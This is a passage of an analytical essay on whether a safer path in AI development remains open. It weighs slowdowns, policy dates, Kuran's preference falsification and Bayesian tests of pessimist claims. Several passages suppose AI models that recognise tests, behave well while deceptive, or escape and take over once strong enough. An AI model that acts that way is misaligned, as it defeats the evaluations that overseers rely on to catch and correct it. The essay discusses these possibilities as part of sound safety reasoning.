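The reason for a slowdown matters as much as its size, because a slowdown could reduce the risk without showing that anyone can control AI. If new models improved more slowly because researchers had run out of good ideas, safety work would gain time, but nobody would have chosen the delay or be able to extend it.

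A slowdown could also take a year to notice. If the record score on Epoch's index rose at half its usual rate, it would be less than four points below trend after six months and about seven below after a year. A single release like Claude Fable 5.2, which beat the previous record by five points, could hide the six-month shortfall.

Similarly, even a huge fall in an AI company's value can be weak evidence of whether investors want slower development. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to bring him back, and it did so 11 days after he left. Investors keeping their money in a company that had announced slower training and stuck to it would be better evidence.

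### Methods that survive the next model

A safer path could be open even if nobody can slow AI, as long as safety methods keep working as models improve. To test this, researchers would publish a method, say in advance what result would count as failure, and then apply the method unchanged to a model built later. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the method until it passes.

Suppose a sound method has a 90% chance of passing on each new generation of AI and an unsound one has a 50% chance. Starting from even odds, one pass raises the chance that the method is sound to 64%, and three independent passes raise it to 85%. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the 50% pass rate, because they think even an unsound method might pass 90% of the time until AI was strong enough to take over. In that case, three passes would leave the chance that the method is sound at 50%.

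This is one of the main sources of their disagreement with people who expect gradual progress. More successful tests can't resolve it unless they include whatever is supposed to make a superintelligence different, such as the ability to recognise a test and a real opportunity to escape. Researchers can imitate those conditions for today's models, but the result is weaker evidence if the model sees through the imitation.

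### Dates to watch

| When | Event | What would favour an open path | What would happen either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi's expected meeting at the G20 in Miami | A timetable for inspections or a shared limit on training | Another statement about human control |
| December 2026 | The year-end defence bill | Limits that also bind American developers | Tighter limits on chip sales to China |
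| January 2027 | Anthropic's postponed training run | A longer delay, or a start that outside evaluators have judged safe | A start on schedule, with only the company's assurance |
| During 2027 | The new Congress | 60 Senate votes for a power to block training | Hearings, and laws on narrower subjects |
| Within a year of the next serious AI incident | The government's response | A binding rule that slows or stops some development | Investigations and voluntary promises |

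The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that chips remain a major dispute between the US and China. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Their support doesn't show that they want to limit AI, because a government determined to win the AI race would want the same restrictions. The restrictions could still help later if they gave the US enough of a lead to slow down safely, or something to trade for inspections.

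Anthropic has promised to delay its next model release further if its safety work falls short. It has also limited internal use of one model while testing continues, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

A start in January would not show that the promise was empty, since the safety work might have succeeded. Suppose the path is 50% likely to be open, and an extension of at least three months has a 20% chance if it is open and a 5% chance if it is closed. Such an extension would raise the chance that the path is open to 80%, while no extension would lower it only to 46%. Either result would be stronger evidence if METR's embedded evaluators could say what standard Anthropic had applied and whether Anthropic had met it.

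The new Congress will probably start with oversight. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety and misalignment incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. However, according to the article, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, though chip controls and children's online safety have better odds.

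If Congress passes no strong AI law in 2027, that will be weak evidence of lock-in, because the veto and the filibuster make that outcome likely either way. A Senate vote would be more informative than the final result. If a bill to block dangerous training runs won 60 votes and Trump vetoed it, the obstacle would be one president with two years left in office. If most Democrats voted against it, after an election in which so many voters said they cared about AI, the opposition would extend well beyond the president, and that would be stronger evidence of lock-in.

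### Why quiet years say little

In 1989 almost nobody expected the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall that year. In a poll taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, about three quarters of East Germans said the peaceful revolution had completely surprised them. The economist Timur Kuran explained why in *Now Out of Never* (1991). Many people had privately opposed their governments but hidden it, because admitting it was dangerous. Kuran calls this *preference falsification*.

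In his model, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must protest openly before they will join. Imagine ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The person whose threshold is 0 protests, so 10% of the group is protesting. Nobody else joins because the next two people are waiting for 20%.

Suppose one of those two has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and her threshold drops to 10%. She joins the protest, bringing it to 20%. The other person with a 20% threshold then joins, bringing it to 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. If the third person's threshold had been 30% instead of 20%, the protest would have stopped at two people. Before the encounter, the two societies look identical, with one protester each. Nobody can tell which one they live in, because nobody knows anyone else's threshold.

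There are signs of something similar in AI. The employees' letter had 1,224 signatures by the day after it appeared in July. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi wrote that the letter noticeably increased his hope of survival, partly because it showed that such a letter could attract so much support. His *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the commentator Ruxandra Teslo, who told a *New York Times* reporter that some of the people building AI want an outside force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own.

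Opinions about what is possible can change quickly too. After Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, Amodei wrote that earlier policy measures had not been enough but had "felt like all that was possible". He thought a few months of evidence about AI's power and risks had changed that.

If change usually comes in sudden bursts, a quiet year is even weaker evidence that the safer path is closed than the worked example implies. Suppose a regulator stops a training run in 10% of years if the path is open and in 2% if it is closed. A year without a stop then lowers the chance that the path is open from 50% to 48%, and ten such years, if independent, lower it to 30%.

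Kuran's theory doesn't show that hidden support for slowing AI is large, and people can also hide opposition to slowing it. An executive who praises restraint in public may privately want to race, and an employee who signs a letter asking for the tools to slow down may not want anyone to use them. The comparison with dictatorships is also loose, because Americans who dislike AI can say so and vote accordingly without much danger. Hidden support is more likely inside companies and governments, where speaking out can end someone's career.

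Optimists can misuse the theory as well. If they explain every quiet year by saying that a revolution is about to start, no number of quiet years can prove them wrong. Waiting a year is also risky if AI is improving, because a path that is still open may close in that time.

### Can anything refute the pessimists?

In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges makes the common complaint that people who believe in inevitable doom have no specific test that would prove them wrong. He says two developments should have made them less worried: strong AI needs far too much computing power for anyone to build it in a basement, and it has turned out to be fairly easy to convey human values to a language model. Because they haven't changed their position, he infers that they don't base it on evidence.

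The argument about computing power is a good one. Some early fears concerned a small project that suddenly improved itself beyond anyone's control. Gyges estimates that perhaps five companies now do frontier research, which leaves far fewer places to watch. Anyone who gave much weight to that earlier scenario should have become less pessimistic. They should also expect a limit to be easier to enforce, because inspectors can find large data centres.

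His point about values is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry about what goals a model will have, because a model can understand human values without sharing them. It is stronger against anyone who thought the main difficulty would be getting a machine to understand those values.

Pessimists can reasonably stay worried after losing one argument if they have others. Suppose someone believes there are three independent routes to disaster and gives each a 40% chance. The total risk is 78%. If new evidence rules out one route, the risk falls to 64%, which is still high. But their estimate has to fall when a route is ruled out, and if it never does, it isn't based on those arguments.

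A pessimist may say that good behaviour on a safety test proves little, because a deceptive model would behave well too. Suppose a dangerous model passes a test 90% of the time and a safe one passes 95% of the time. If we start from even odds, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe to 51%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. It is consistent to learn little from a pass and a lot from a failure, but not to treat both as evidence of danger.

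Some pessimists have become more hopeful, so the charge that they never change their minds is also too broad. After ChatGPT, MIRI became more hopeful about politics, though not about alignment, and the employees' letter raised thezvi's hopes. But nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, so pessimists especially need to say which earlier results would count against their view.

A pessimist about control should change their mind if a regulator stopped a training run and the company neither moved it nor got the decision reversed. A verified agreement between the US and China would be even better evidence. A pessimist about alignment should become more hopeful if a method published today still worked, without changes, on several generations of stronger models, including models that had a real chance to cheat. These results should surprise someone who had thought the position hopeless, though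 they wouldn't prove that superintelligence was safe.

Optimists should also say what evidence would change their minds. Gyges says he would worry more if any of his main technical arguments proved badly wrong for systems near the cutting edge. He considers his energy argument the weakest, because future chips or algorithms could be much more efficient. People can measure that by tracking how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely also needs a stated test.

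The strongest evidence against a safer path would be an AI disaster that governments didn't respond to. Suppose AI indisputably killed thousands of people. If a safer path were still open, there might be only a 20% chance that no major government would pass a binding rule within a year, compared with 90% if it were closed. A year without such a rule would then lower the probability that the path is open from 50% to 18%, about as much as four or five ordinary quiet years would. The attack on Hugging Face did too little harm to be a test of this kind.

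### When to give up

Trying to reach a safer path can be worthwhile even if the path is probably closed. Suppose an effort uses 1 unit of resources, success is worth 100 units, and the effort would raise the chance of success by five percentage points if the path is open and not at all if it is closed. If *p* is the chance that the path is open, the expected gain is *p* × 0.05 × 100, or 5*p* units. That is more than the 1 unit used whenever *p* is above 20%.

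The threshold depends heavily on how much the effort would achieve. If it would add ten points, it is worthwhile when the chance that the path is open is above 10%. If it would add only one, it isn't worthwhile even when the path is certainly open. Many people who feel like giving up may be in the second situation. The path could still be open even though their own campaign isn't doing much, in which case a different campaign might be worth trying.

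Deciding whether to keep trying to slow AI should include considering what else the same people and money could do. Alignment research can help even if nobody can slow AI, and work on jobs or children's safety can help even if superintelligence never arrives. So someone who became sure that the pace of AI was fixed would have a reason to change what they worked on, but not necessarily to stop working.

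The best effort to prevent human extinction is the one that removes the most risk for its cost. Valuing success at 100 times the cost may seem far too low when success means preventing extinction, and with a large enough value, almost any chance of success would justify almost any effort. But that value would apply to every effort that might prevent extinction, so it wouldn't help us choose between them.

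The calculation also assumes that a failed effort does no harm. Suppose an effort would add five points on an open path, but could also provoke a reaction that took away two. Its net effect would then be three points, and it would be worthwhile only if the chance of "open" were above 33%. An effort that took away more than it added would never be worthwhile. Sabotage, threats and knowingly exaggerated claims could do this kind of harm, though people who think a safer path is almost closed may feel they have nothing to lose by them. An attack on a data centre would do the most damage to their cause if the path were still open, because it would turn voters and officials against people they might otherwise have listened to.
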